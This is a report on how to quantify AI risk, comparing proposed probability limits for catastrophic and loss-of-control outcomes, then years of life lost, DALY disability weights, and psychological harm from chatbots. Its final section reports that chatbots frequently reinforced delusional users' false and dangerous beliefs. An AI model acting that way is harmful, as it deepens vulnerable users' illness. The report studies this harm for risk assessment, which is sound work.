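A limit for AI could also cap the increase in a risk instead of its total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. The paper specifies neither number. Anyone who takes them from chemical safety has to choose between the British and Dutch lines, which already differ by a factor of 10,000 at 1,000 deaths.

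*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should have to prove that their risks are below limits set by a regulator. Its example limits are 1 in 100,000 each for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other major threats to national security; 1 in 10,000 each for misinformation and discrimination; and 1 in 1,000 each for economic shocks and extreme concentration of power. The paper offers these figures only as illustrations and gives no time period, so they could apply to a year, a model or a company's lifetime. The limits also apply to each category separately, so a developer exactly at all eight would have about a 1 in 450 chance of causing at least one of the outcomes, if the outcomes were independent.

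Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggests a much lower figure. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that Russell compares a tolerated nuclear meltdown risk of one in a million a year with a possible limit of one in 100 million for extinction by AI, similar to the risk from an asteroid. Some chief executives put the chance of extinction nearer one in ten, so Russell concludes that they are "off by a factor of 10m". That factor is too large if the asteroid figure is yearly and the executives' estimate covers a longer period. One in ten over a decade, for example, is about 1% a year, which is still a million times the asteroid figure.

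The nuclear comparison also needs care. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, an online collection of safety limits, lists maximum yearly probabilities of reactor core damage of 10⁻⁴ in the United States and 10⁻⁵ in France. One in a million is closer to the limits for a large release of radioactivity. All of these limits apply to each reactor, so a country's total risk depends on how many reactors it has. The collection's space flight limits apply to each launch and allow a risk to the public of at most 1 in 10,000. A limit for each AI model would likewise allow more total risk every time a developer released another model.

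The table compares the figures for an event that kills everyone.

| Proposal or extension | Limit | Period | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, loss of control | 1 in 100,000 | not stated | 80,000 |
| Compton, atmospheric ignition | 3 in a million | the bomb tests | 24,000 |
| Russell, extinction by AI | 1 in 100 million | apparently a year | 80 |
| British line, extended | 10⁻¹² | a year | 0.01 |
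| Dutch rule, one source for the world | 3×10⁻¹⁵ | a year | 0.00003 |
| Kent, present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ | a year | 0.000008 |

By Kent's test, the first three are not negligible. Someone who defends Russell's figure has to justify allowing AI to kill 80 people a year on average, and might reasonably answer that AI's benefits are worth it. Road traffic kills far more people, but drivers get much of the benefit of driving, while an extinction risk falls on everybody, including people who never use AI.

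More recent proposals mostly concern how to use a limit instead of what it should be. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, and decline to give definitive likelihoods. They suggest comparing the threshold with the upper end of the estimate's confidence interval instead of its average. They also warn against judging a model only by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with models already available. If each release added 10% to the risk of the one before, the risk would grow almost elevenfold over 25 releases.

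In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government or outside agency build forecasting models with read-only access to every leading laboratory's code and research notes. The models would regularly forecast the probability of events such as a biological disaster over the next one to 12 months, and a high forecast would trigger regulation. Short-term forecasts of common events would soon show how well calibrated the models were, but would provide little evidence about the accuracy of one-in-a-million forecasts.

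In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), this reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. These figures are judgements made for a scenario, but even the lower one is about 40,000 times the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested. The cap reflects what the group thinks regulation could achieve among competing companies, and nobody has called a 40% risk acceptable.

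### Whether to state a number

Existing AI thresholds rarely include a tolerable probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, a phrase too vague to enforce consistently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a July assessment of AI companies, recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

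The best argument for stating a numerical limit is the same as for an explicit harm unit. A developer who releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it states one, and people can object only to a figure they can see. Kent wanted acceptable limits agreed before anyone proposed a dangerous experiment, because otherwise scientists with a stake in the project would choose the limit after seeing the risk estimate.

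The main argument against extending limit lines this far is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with a limit. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A number can also seem more precise than its author intended. Inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), although almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane or a reactor. Companies also have an incentive to seek favorable estimates, and one that must show a risk below 10⁻⁸ will probably find someone willing to provide that figure.

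Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. This resembles the Dutch approach to dikes and seems the most workable use of a limit at present. However, it leaves the hardest step, estimating how many deaths a capability could cause, to expert judgement.

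Another option is to replace the fixed limit with the British ALARP rule. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests this because even a tiny chance of existential catastrophe appears to make the severity infinite. The number of deaths is finite, though, and applying ALARP still requires a probability to determine how much precaution is reasonable. Suppose a measure would remove a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone. That would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year, worth about £13 billion at the £1.65 million per death that Britain's safety regulator used in 2008. If the chance were one in a billion, the measure would be worth £13 million. ALARP would therefore require very different spending depending on the probability, and evidence is unlikely to settle which probability is right.

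A limit is more useful for rejecting systems than for approving them. No assessor can show that a risk is below 10⁻⁸, but an estimate of 1% or 10% is above every limit in the table, even if it is 100 times too high. The choice between the British and Dutch slopes would matter only if estimates were low enough to fall between the limits.

CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. Russell said in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* that governments should set acceptable levels for each type of consequence. A legislature could write, for example, that all advanced AI systems together may cause an event with a million or more deaths at most once in 5 million years, judged by the upper end of the assessors' range. No developer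 could currently prove that it complied, so the law would also have to state whether developers may continue without proof.

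## Choosing between deaths and life-years

All the limit lines so far count the death of a child the same as the death of a 90-year-old. Health economists usually count years of life lost (YLL) instead, so a younger person's death adds more to the total. YLL is the part of the DALY that covers early death, and an assessor can use it alone as another way of counting deaths.

### Calculating years of life lost

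The calculation has four steps.

1. Sort the deaths by age.
2. Look up the remaining life expectancy at each age in a reference life table.
3. Multiply the deaths at each age by the years remaining.
4. Add up the products.

In symbols, if Dₐ people die at age a and the table gives them Lₐ more years, then YLL = Σ DₐLₐ.

Most analysts take their life table from the Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, a worldwide estimate of deaths and illness coordinated by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table* combines the lowest death rates observed at each age in any location with more than 5 million people, so it describes an imaginary population. The study's latest edition, *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (2025), still multiplies deaths by a standard life expectancy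 of this kind.

| Age at death | Years lost, 2019 table |
|---|---|
| Birth | about 89 |
| 15 | 74.1 |
| 25 | about 64 |
| 65 | 25.7 |
| 75 | 17.1 |
| 80 | about 13 |
| 85 | 10.0 |
| 90 | 7.6 |

Suppose one disaster kills 100,000 people aged about 80 and another kills 100,000 aged about 25. The first causes a loss of 1.3 million life-years (100,000 × 13) and the second 6.4 million (100,000 × 64), almost five times as many.

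The 80-year-olds lose 13 years rather than nine because people who reach 80 have survived the risks that kill others earlier. Some older methods ignore this, including one described in the German review *Years of life lost* that counts only the years up to a fixed age of 65 or 70. Under that method, a death at 60 counts as five or ten years lost, and the disaster that killed 100,000 people aged 80 would count as none.

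The GBD study uses the same life-expectancy table everywhere, so a death at 25 counts the same in Chad as in Japan. National tables would give more realistic figures, but they would give less weight to deaths in poor countries. Even in a rich country, the table overstates the loss for someone who was already seriously ill.

Analysts often know only the broad age group of each person who died, so they must choose an age within it. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, used the oldest age, so every death between 15 and 64 counted as 25.7 years of life lost. This is a deliberate underestimate, since a 20-year-old loses about 69. *The mortality burden related to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021* used the youngest part of each broad group for Albania, Türkiye and Kazakhstan. For people aged 65 to 74, the choice is between roughly 26 and 17 years per death, which can change the total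 by half.

Studies also use different editions of the table. *Quantifying years of life lost in Australia* used the GBD table from 2010, partly because it gives a figure for every single year of age. That edition puts life expectancy at birth at 86 years.

### Discounting and age weights

The DALY's makers first published it in 1993, in a World Bank report. Their original version discounted future years at 3% a year, so a year of life counted for less the longer after the death it would have been lived. With continuous discounting at a rate r, a loss of L years counts as

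(1 − e^(−rL)) / r.

For a death at 25, L is 64 and the result is 28.4 years. The last of those 64 years counts as about 0.15 of a year. No death can count for more than 1/0.03, or 33.3 years, however young the victim.

The original DALY also gave extra weight to years lived in young adulthood, partly because surveys had found that many people valued those years more and partly because young adults support children and parents. The weight at age x was 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x). It peaked at 1.52 at age 25, fell below 1 at about 55 and was 0.54 at 80. The table applies each version to the 2019 life expectancies.

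| Version | Death at birth | Death at 25 | Death at 80 | Ratio, 25 to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting or age weights | 89 | 64 | 13 | 4.9 |
| 3% discounting | 31.0 | 28.4 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| 3% discounting and age weights | 33.4 | 33.2 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

Discounting alone narrows the gap between the losses counted for a young person's death and an old person's, because it removes most of the value of the young person's later years. Adding age weights more than reverses that effect. Under the full 1990s formula, a newborn's death counts about the same as a 25-year-old's, although the newborn loses 25 more years of life.

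Economists had a practical reason for discounting health. A ministry that discounts costs but not health can always make a programme look better by postponing it, because the discounted cost falls while the health benefit stays the same. But this argument is about when to spend, and it is a less convincing reason to count a death at 25 as a loss of 28 years.

In its 2010 edition, the GBD study dropped both adjustments and, among other changes, replaced its separate life tables for men and women with a single one (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*). The same edition redefined the severity of an illness as a loss of health instead of a judgement about the social value of preventing it. Removing the age weights fits that definition, because a person is not healthier at 25 than at 60 just because more people depend on them.

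According to Turner and colleagues, economic evaluations often still discount future years of life, following each country's guidelines. The same death at 25 can therefore count as 64 DALYs in a study of disease burden and 28 in a study of whether a vaccine is worth buying. The two figures are not comparable unless the reader adjusts for discounting.

### Life-years per death in real disasters

Worldwide, the average death in 2023 meant about 30 years of life lost (YLLs), which is the 1.81 billion YLLs in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* divided by about 60 million deaths. Counting life-years instead of deaths changes which cause ranks first. Heart disease caused by narrowed arteries kills the most people, but disorders of newborn babies accounted for the most lost life-years in every year from 1990 to 2023 except 2021, when COVID-19 did.

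Pandemics differ greatly in the ages of the people they kill. Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and colleagues (2021), in *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries*, found an average loss of 16 years per death. The 1918 influenza was unusually deadly for young adults. Its American victims were about 27 years old on average, according to Viboud, Miller and colleagues' 2010 study of deaths in the 2009 influenza pandemic. A death at that age loses about 62 years of life on the 2019 table, roughly four times the COVID-19 figure. With 1918 life expectancies, the loss would be under 40 years, because fewer people then lived to old age.

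The 2009 pandemic shows a change in ranking more clearly. Viboud and colleagues estimated that it killed between 7,500 and 44,100 Americans in its first eight months, and that the victims were 37 years old on average and lost about 45 life-years each. At the low estimate, the pandemic killed far fewer people than a typical winter dominated by the more severe H3N2 influenza, but caused roughly the same loss of life-years because H3N2 victims average about 76 years old.

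Heatwaves mostly kill old people. About four-fifths of the roughly 15,000 people who died in the French heatwave of August 2003 were 75 or older, which suggests at most 15 life-years per death on the 2019 table. The true loss was probably smaller, since many of the victims were frail.

Earthquakes have no typical number of life-years lost per death, because the ages of the dead depend on which buildings collapse and at what hour. The Kobe earthquake of 1995 struck before dawn and destroyed many old wooden houses. More than half of its roughly 6,400 victims were over 60, so the average loss was perhaps 35 years. The Kashmir earthquake of 2005 struck during morning lessons and killed about 17,000 schoolchildren, each of whom lost 70 years or more. On these rough figures, the Kobe victims lost about as many life-years in total as the victims of the French heatwave, although fewer than half as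 many people died.

The same disease can kill people at different ages in different countries. *Effects of covid-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality in 2020* attributes 62% of the fall in American men's life expectancy to deaths before 65, compared with 26% in Spain. Such differences don't always change a ranking, though. Madden ranked countries by their excess deaths in 2020–2022 and then by life-years lost, and the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.98). Madden gave every death between 15 and 64 the same value, which may have hidden some differences. Still, the choice between deaths and life-years probably matters much less for comparing countries hit by one disease than for comparing an influenza that kills the young with a heatwave.

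### The dispute over old and disabled people

Supporters of life-years point out that a death can only be postponed. Counting deaths treats a delay of a week the same as a delay of 60 years. Life-years measure how much time the victim lost, which is a large part of what makes death bad. Some supporters also argue from fairness that an 80-year-old has already had most of a long life, while a 25-year-old has not.

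Opponents reply that an old person may value their remaining years as much as anyone does, and that governments owe every citizen equal protection. The law doesn't treat the murder of a pensioner as less serious because the victim had fewer years left. Madden insists that the higher figure for a young person's death is only a different way of measuring mortality, not an "ethical" weight. That is fair when the figure is used to describe a pandemic. But if a ministry uses life-years to divide a safety budget, the figure becomes an ethical weight, even if it wasn't intended as one.

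The objection about disability depends on how analysts calculate the years. Turner and colleagues raise it against the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a related measure that multiplies each year by the quality of the person's health, so extending the life of someone in poor health counts for less. YLL with a standard table doesn't have this problem, because a death at 40 counts as the same number of lost years whether or not the person was disabled. The problem returns if an analyst replaces the standard table with the shorter life expectancy of people who have a particular condition. Analysts therefore have to choose between describing the loss more accurately and valuing disabled people's lives equally.

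In 2003, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) met strong opposition for valuing older people's lives less than younger people's. In one version of its analysis of Clear Skies, a proposal to cut pollution from power plants, it valued the life of a person over 70 at $2.3 million and a younger person's at $3.7 million, according to Reason's *cost of living* (2003). Critics called this the "senior death discount", and protesters wore stickers about a 37% senior discount, as the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* reported. The agency was also counting life-years at the urging of the White House budget office. Center for Effective Government's *EPA* objected that this too would weaken protection for the elderly.

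The version with the discount put the benefits of Clear Skies at $11 billion, compared with $93 billion in the main analysis. Most of that gap must come from other assumptions, because even if every victim had been over 70, the 37% discount would have left about $59 billion. The discount was also a smaller reduction than a strict count of life-years would give, since under that count a death at 75 counts a quarter as much as a death at 20.

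The agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, gave up the method on May 7, 2003, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*. "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making," she told one hearing. The discount did not disappear at once. In *Cheapening the Value Of Life*, the environmental campaign group NRDC complained that officials had moved it into a "sensitivity" analysis at the end of a proposed rule on diesel engines. Reporting the figure there is arguably more honest than hiding it, but the group feared that opponents of regulation would use it in court.

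### The price of a life-year and current official practice

Some agencies convert life-years to money with the value of a statistical life-year. The usual method is to divide the value of a statistical life by the average number of years the people it describes have left. If that value is $10 million and the average is 40 years, each year is worth $250,000, so a death at 80 costs $3.25 million and a death at 25 costs $16 million. Discounting future years at 3% reduces the 40 years to 23.3 and raises the value of each year to about $430,000, so the two deaths cost about $4.6 million and $12.2 million.

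Using the same price for every life-year implies that people's willingness to pay for safety falls in proportion to the years they have left. Many older people would pay much more than that. If 80-year-olds would pay as much as everyone else for the same cut in risk, each of their remaining years would be worth about $770,000, and counting deaths would give the same answer as counting life-years.

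The White House budget office acknowledged this problem in Circular A-4, its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis. It told agencies to present results in both lives and life-years, and to value each life-year more highly for older people. The Biden administration replaced the circular in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to bring the 2003 version back. A year later, in a rule on gas turbines, the EPA declined to put any money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The EPA therefore didn't have to choose between deaths and life-years, but it left deaths from those pollutants out of the comparison with costs.

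Health agencies rely on life-years much more than safety regulators do. Britain judges new medicines by their cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), while its workplace safety regulator has valued each prevented death the same whatever the person's age. In the United States, by contrast, federal law has since 2010 barred Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

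### When the choice matters for AI

If a disaster killed people of all ages in proportion to their numbers, the average victim would be about 33, the average age of the world's population, and would lose roughly 56 years on the 2019 table. The average loss would be about 42 years in Japan, where people are older, and about 69 in Niger, where they are much younger. Switching from deaths to life-years therefore multiplies the toll of every such disaster, such as a nuclear war started by a faulty warning system or an AI system that killed everybody, by a similar factor and rarely changes their order.

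Choosing between deaths and life-years also can't reverse a ranking if one risk kills many more people than the other. On the 2019 table, a newborn's death loses about 89 life-years and a 90-year-old's loses 7.6, a ratio of about 12. So unless many of the victims are over 90, a risk that kills more than 12 times as many people will also cause the loss of more life-years. Estimates of how often an AI-assisted attack would succeed can differ a hundredfold, as the section on F-N curves showed, so an assessor comparing two such attacks should usually put more effort into estimating their frequency than into choosing the unit.

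The choice matters when the death tolls are closer and the victims' ages differ. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients to treat first, and its errors kill 40 people a year, aged about 80. A chatbot contributes to ten suicides a year among 16-year-olds. The hospital system causes four times as many deaths, but about 730 life-years are lost in the chatbot case and 520 in the hospital case. The hospital figure may be too high because the patients were already ill, and lowering it would widen the gap.

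Life-years are harder to estimate for pandemics because nobody knows in advance whom a new pathogen would kill. If the victims resembled those of COVID-19, the same number of deaths would mean about a quarter as many lost life-years as if they resembled those of the 1918 flu. The first section's total of 200 life-years for the pathogen release assumed 40 lost years per death, which is about right for people who die at 50. That assumption affected the total as much as the number of deaths did.

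The safest rule is to report deaths and life-years side by side and state four things with them:

- the ages assumed for the victims, and the reason for assuming them;
- the life table and its edition;
- the discount rate, or the fact that there is none;
- the result under a different age pattern, if the ages are uncertain.

For the pathogen, the entry could read: "We expect five deaths a year. This is a loss of 280 life-years if the pathogen kills all ages alike, 80 if most victims are about 76, and 320 if most are about 25, based on the GBD 2019 table without discounting." If switching from deaths to life-years reverses the ranking of two risks, the assessor should show both rankings and identify the age group responsible. The decision-maker then has to say openly how much a victim's age should count.

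## Weighting injury and illness

Years of life lost count only the dead. If a driverless car kills one passenger and leaves another with permanent brain damage, the survivor adds nothing to the total. The other half of the DALY, years lived with disability (YLD), covers survivors:

YLD = cases × disability weight × duration in years.

The disability weight is the severity of an illness on the DALY's scale from 0 to 1. At a weight of 0.5, two years of illness count the same as one year lost to death. Doctors can count cases and time recoveries, but no instrument measures severity on this scale, so researchers have to ask people to judge it.

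### How survey answers become weights

The GBD study has used the same method since its 2010 edition.

1. Experts write a short description of each health state in everyday words, usually without naming the disease. For severe depression, they describe someone with overwhelming sadness who can't function in daily life and sometimes wants to die.
2. A survey presents two imaginary people, each with one of these descriptions, and asks which of them is healthier. Most respondents answer 15 such questions about randomly chosen pairs.
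3. A statistical model turns the answers into a score for each state.
4. Another set of questions, about health programmes, ties the scores to the scale from 0 to 1.

The model in step 3 is a probit regression, which assumes that people disagree more when two states are similar. If state i has the score sᵢ, the share of people who call the person in state i healthier than the person in state j is

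P = Φ(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores mean that respondents split evenly. A gap of 1 means that 84% agree, and a gap of 2 means that 98% do. This assumption is convenient but doubtful. Nearly everybody would call a person who has lost one toe healthier than a person who has lost two, and that doesn't make the second toe a large loss.

The scores show how far apart the states are, but not how close any of them is to death, so respondents also compare two programmes. One has saved 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly, and the other has saved a larger number from a lifelong but nonfatal condition. If someone considers 1,000 deaths and 5,000 cases of the condition equally bad, its weight is 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. Researchers asked these questions about 30 states, fitted a line between the scores and the logit of the resulting weights, ln(w/(1 −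 w)), and used it to convert the other states' scores into weights.

The number of people saved from the lifelong condition ranged from 1,500 to 10,000, so only weights between about 0.67 and 0.1 can be estimated directly from the answers. A quarter of the weights in the 2010 edition are below 0.05 and therefore depend on the fitted line. An assessor would need these low weights to measure mild harms to many people.

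### The people behind the numbers

For the original DALY of 1993, a panel of public health experts assigned weights to six broad classes of disability, according to Turner and colleagues. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* describes how ten health experts rated 483 conditions for the 1996 version. They used person trade-offs, which come in two forms. In the first, raters judge how many blind people, for example, a programme would have to keep alive for a year to match the benefit of keeping 1,000 healthy people alive for a year. In the second, they judge how many blind people it would have to cure for a year to match that benefit.

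If blindness has the weight w, the consistent answers are 1,000/(1 − w) to the question about survival and 1,000/w to the question about cure. At the old weight of 0.6, they are 2,500 and about 1,667. An expert who thought a blind person's life worth as much as anyone's would answer 1,000 to the question about survival. That makes w equal to 0, which means curing blindness has no value. The organisers required consistency, so such an expert had to change one of the answers. Arnesen and Nord (1999), in *The value of DALY life*, objected that this forced people to go against their ethical beliefs and devalue disabled lives.

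Dutch researchers who had run a workshop on the method replied that the weights describe how severe a condition is, not how much a person's life is worth. They added that without weights, preventing or curing a disability would bring no measurable benefit, which would itself discriminate against disabled people. Arnesen and Nord answered that they were criticising the questions, whatever the intention behind them. Arnesen and Nord had the stronger argument, and the GBD study later stopped using person trade-offs.

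For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed the general public instead (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people from 167 countries answered online. The Bangladesh sample came from one rural subdistrict, the Tanzania sample from the island of Pemba and the Peru sample from metropolitan Lima. The online respondents were volunteers, 93% of whom had higher education, and only they answered the questions about programmes.

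The 2013 revision added responses from 30,660 people in internet panels in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and extended the list from 220 states to 235. The European survey also repeated the questions that asked people to choose between health programmes. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) found that raising the number of illnesses a programme prevented from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share of people choosing it by only 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on their education, so many respondents were probably answering at random.

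The revision therefore kept the 2010 link between illness and death, which came from online volunteers. Every comparison between a death and an illness in the GBD study still depends on a fairly small number of answers from highly educated people who chose to take part. The 2021 edition, set out in *Global incidence, prevalence, years lived with disability (YLDs), disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs)*, used the same surveys.

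### Weights for harms that AI could cause

These weights come from the 2013 revision, *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015). "Treated" usually means that an amputee has an artificial limb or a burn patient has had proper care.

| Health state | Weight | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder, mild | 0.030 | 0.018–0.046 |
| Anxiety disorder, severe | 0.523 | 0.362–0.677 |
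| Depressive episode, mild | 0.145 | 0.099–0.209 |
| Depressive episode, moderate | 0.396 | 0.267–0.531 |
| Depressive episode, severe | 0.658 | 0.477–0.807 |
| Schizophrenia, acute | 0.778 | 0.606–0.900 |
| Poisoning, short term | 0.163 | 0.109–0.227 |
| One leg amputated, treated | 0.039 | 0.023–0.059 |
| One leg amputated, untreated | 0.173 | 0.118–0.240 |
| Large burns, short term | 0.314 | 0.211–0.441 |
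| Large burns, long term, treated | 0.135 | 0.092–0.190 |
| Brain injury, long term, minor | 0.094 | 0.063–0.133 |
| Brain injury, long term, severe | 0.637 | 0.462–0.789 |

DALYs weight mental illness heavily. A year of severe depression counts as much as 17 years with an amputated leg and a good prosthesis, and a year of even mild depression counts as much as nearly four. Amputees would almost certainly count toward California's threshold of 50 people dead or seriously injured, but it is much less clear that people with depression would. Psychological harm will therefore probably rank higher when an assessor switches from casualties to DALYs.

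The same amputation has a disability weight more than four times as high without treatment, so the burden of an accident depends partly on the country's health system.

### New cases and existing cases

Suppose the two passengers in the driverless car were both 25. The one who died lost about 64 years on the GBD life table. The other has severe brain damage and lives another 60 years. Counting new cases, an assessor enters the whole future loss in the year of the crash:

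1 case × 0.637 × 60 years = 38.2 YLD.

The crash therefore causes about 102 DALYs. If the assessor counts existing cases, they multiply the number of people living with the injury in a given year by the weight. Under this method, the survivor adds 0.637 YLD in the year of the crash and in each following year.

The two methods give the same result for short illnesses that occur at a steady rate. If 10,000 people a year have an episode of moderate depression that lasts six months, counting new cases gives 10,000 × 0.396 × 0.5 = 1,980 YLD. At any moment 5,000 people are ill, so counting current cases also gives 5,000 × 0.396 = 1,980 YLD.

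The GBD study counts existing cases, which suits a health ministry that needs to know how much illness it must treat this year. Counting this way is wrong for judging a single accident or a new AI system, because years of life lost include the whole future of the person who died. If the assessor adds only the first year of a survivor's injury, brain damage looks about a hundredth as serious as death, although the disability weights imply that it is more than half as bad.

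### Agreement between countries and changes between rounds

Respondents from different cultures mostly agreed in the 2010 surveys about what makes a person healthy, although critics of the 1996 weights had expected them to disagree. The correlation between each survey's scores and the pooled scores was 0.9 or higher everywhere except Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. The correlation was 0.89 even between the highly educated online volunteers and the respondents on Pemba, who had the least schooling. Individuals were less consistent. When respondents in the 2010 and 2013 rounds saw the same pair twice, 71% gave the same answer both times, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

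Particular weights can differ greatly even when the correlation is high. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues surveyed 37,318 people in Japan for *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (2021). Of the 226 weights they could compare with the 2013 revision, 55 differed by more than a factor of two. The surveys also provide little evidence on how people in different countries compare illness with death, because the 2010 household interviews left out the questions about programmes. The most recent Dutch study, Haagsma and Charalampous's *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (2024), had nearly 4,000 respondents but used existing weights to place their answers on the scale, so it could not test the link to death either.

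Wording has moved some weights much further than geography has.

| Health state | Before 2010 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.195 | 0.187 |
| Complete hearing loss | up to 0.33 | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | – | 0.047 | 0.296 |

The disability weight for hearing loss rose more than sixfold after researchers added to its description that the person has trouble communicating and relating to others. The weight for spinal injury rose by about the same factor after they mentioned incontinence. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* gives complete hearing loss a weight of 0.669, three times the 2013 figure and 20 times the 2010 one.

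Most weights did not behave like this. The correlation between the 2010 and 2013 weights was 0.992 across all the states common to both rounds. But someone assessing AI harm is likely to need weights for states that nobody has described, such as distress after a deepfake or dependence on a companion chatbot. The first description of such a state could easily leave out the symptom that matters most.

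### The objections of disability scholars

The choice of respondents is disputed. The GBD study relies mostly on people who have never had the condition they are rating, although those who have lived with it for years know it best. Salomon and colleagues argue that patients know their own condition but not the others on the list. They add that patients adapt, so someone who has got used to a wheelchair may report little loss even though their legs still don't work.

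Many disabled people see adaptation as evidence that outsiders exaggerate the loss from disability. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *When all you have is a DALY everything looks like disease* (2018), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes said at a 2018 conference that many disabled people don't mind utilitarian decisions as such, but object that DALYs are inaccurate.

The GBD researchers reply that their weights measure loss of health, not loss of welfare. On this view, a deaf person can have an excellent life and still have lost hearing. The distinction is reasonable, but the researchers have not kept to it strictly, since the trouble relating to others that raised the weight for deafness is arguably a social effect. The distinction also means that decision-makers cannot use a DALY total to judge how much worse people's lives have become, because the measure is designed to leave out most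 aspects of life.

An alternative is to derive injury weights from patients' own reports. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016) did this in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, using health questionnaires completed by 29,770 injured people in five countries. The method needs follow-up data from victims, so it works for burns and fractures but not for harms too new for anyone to have collected such data.

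Esposito and Hassoun examine the objection that DALYs discriminate when people use them to decide whom to save. Suppose two patients would each live another 40 years if rescued, and one already has a treated spinal injury with a weight of 0.296. Saving either prevents 40 years of life lost. But the patient with the injury will live with it for those 40 years, which adds 11.8 YLD, so saving them averts only 28.2 DALYs. A programme that minimised total DALYs would save the other patient.

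An assessor of AI harm can avoid this result by counting only the harm the AI system caused. The system did not cause the old spinal injury, so if it killed both patients, each death would count as 40 years lost.

Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, objected more broadly that the DALY's creators confused measuring illness with deciding who should get help, two tasks that require different information. A poor patient without family may need help more than a rich one with the same disease, but the weights are the same for both. They therefore argued that allocating money to minimise total DALYs is unfair. In 2010 the GBD study switched to measuring only loss of health, which resolves the objection for anyone who only compares burdens, but not for someone who divides a safety budget by DALYs alone.

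### Chatbots and psychosis

Psychological harm linked to chatbots is a useful test case because companies, doctors and journalists have all collected evidence about it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, respectively.

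The number of cases is the best of the inputs, but it is still weak. The estimate is based on possible signs in conversations rather than diagnoses, and it covers only one company's users. It also doesn't show that illness is more common among them than in the general population. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so if ChatGPT's users had the same rate, more than 2 million of them would have it anyway. Surveys of use don't help, because they measure exposure rather than harm. For example, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein found that more than half of over 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state were using chatbots, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026).

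The severity of the cases is partly known. The GBD list has weights for acute schizophrenia (0.778) and a manic episode (0.492), but none for a delusion that grows out of conversations with a chatbot. Duration is mostly a guess, because nobody has followed a representative group of these users until they recovered. If the weekly figure stays steady all year, an assessor can count existing cases without knowing how long they last, but would need a duration to estimate the effect of a new model.

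The input with the least evidence is the share of the illness that the chatbot caused. If users are R times as likely to become ill as they would be without the chatbot, the share among users is

(R − 1)/R.

For example, an R of 1.1 gives a share of 9%. Nobody knows R for chatbots and psychosis. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis which found that chatbots frequently reinforced false and even dangerous beliefs. This makes harm plausible, but it doesn't show how many of these users would have been just as ill without a chatbot.

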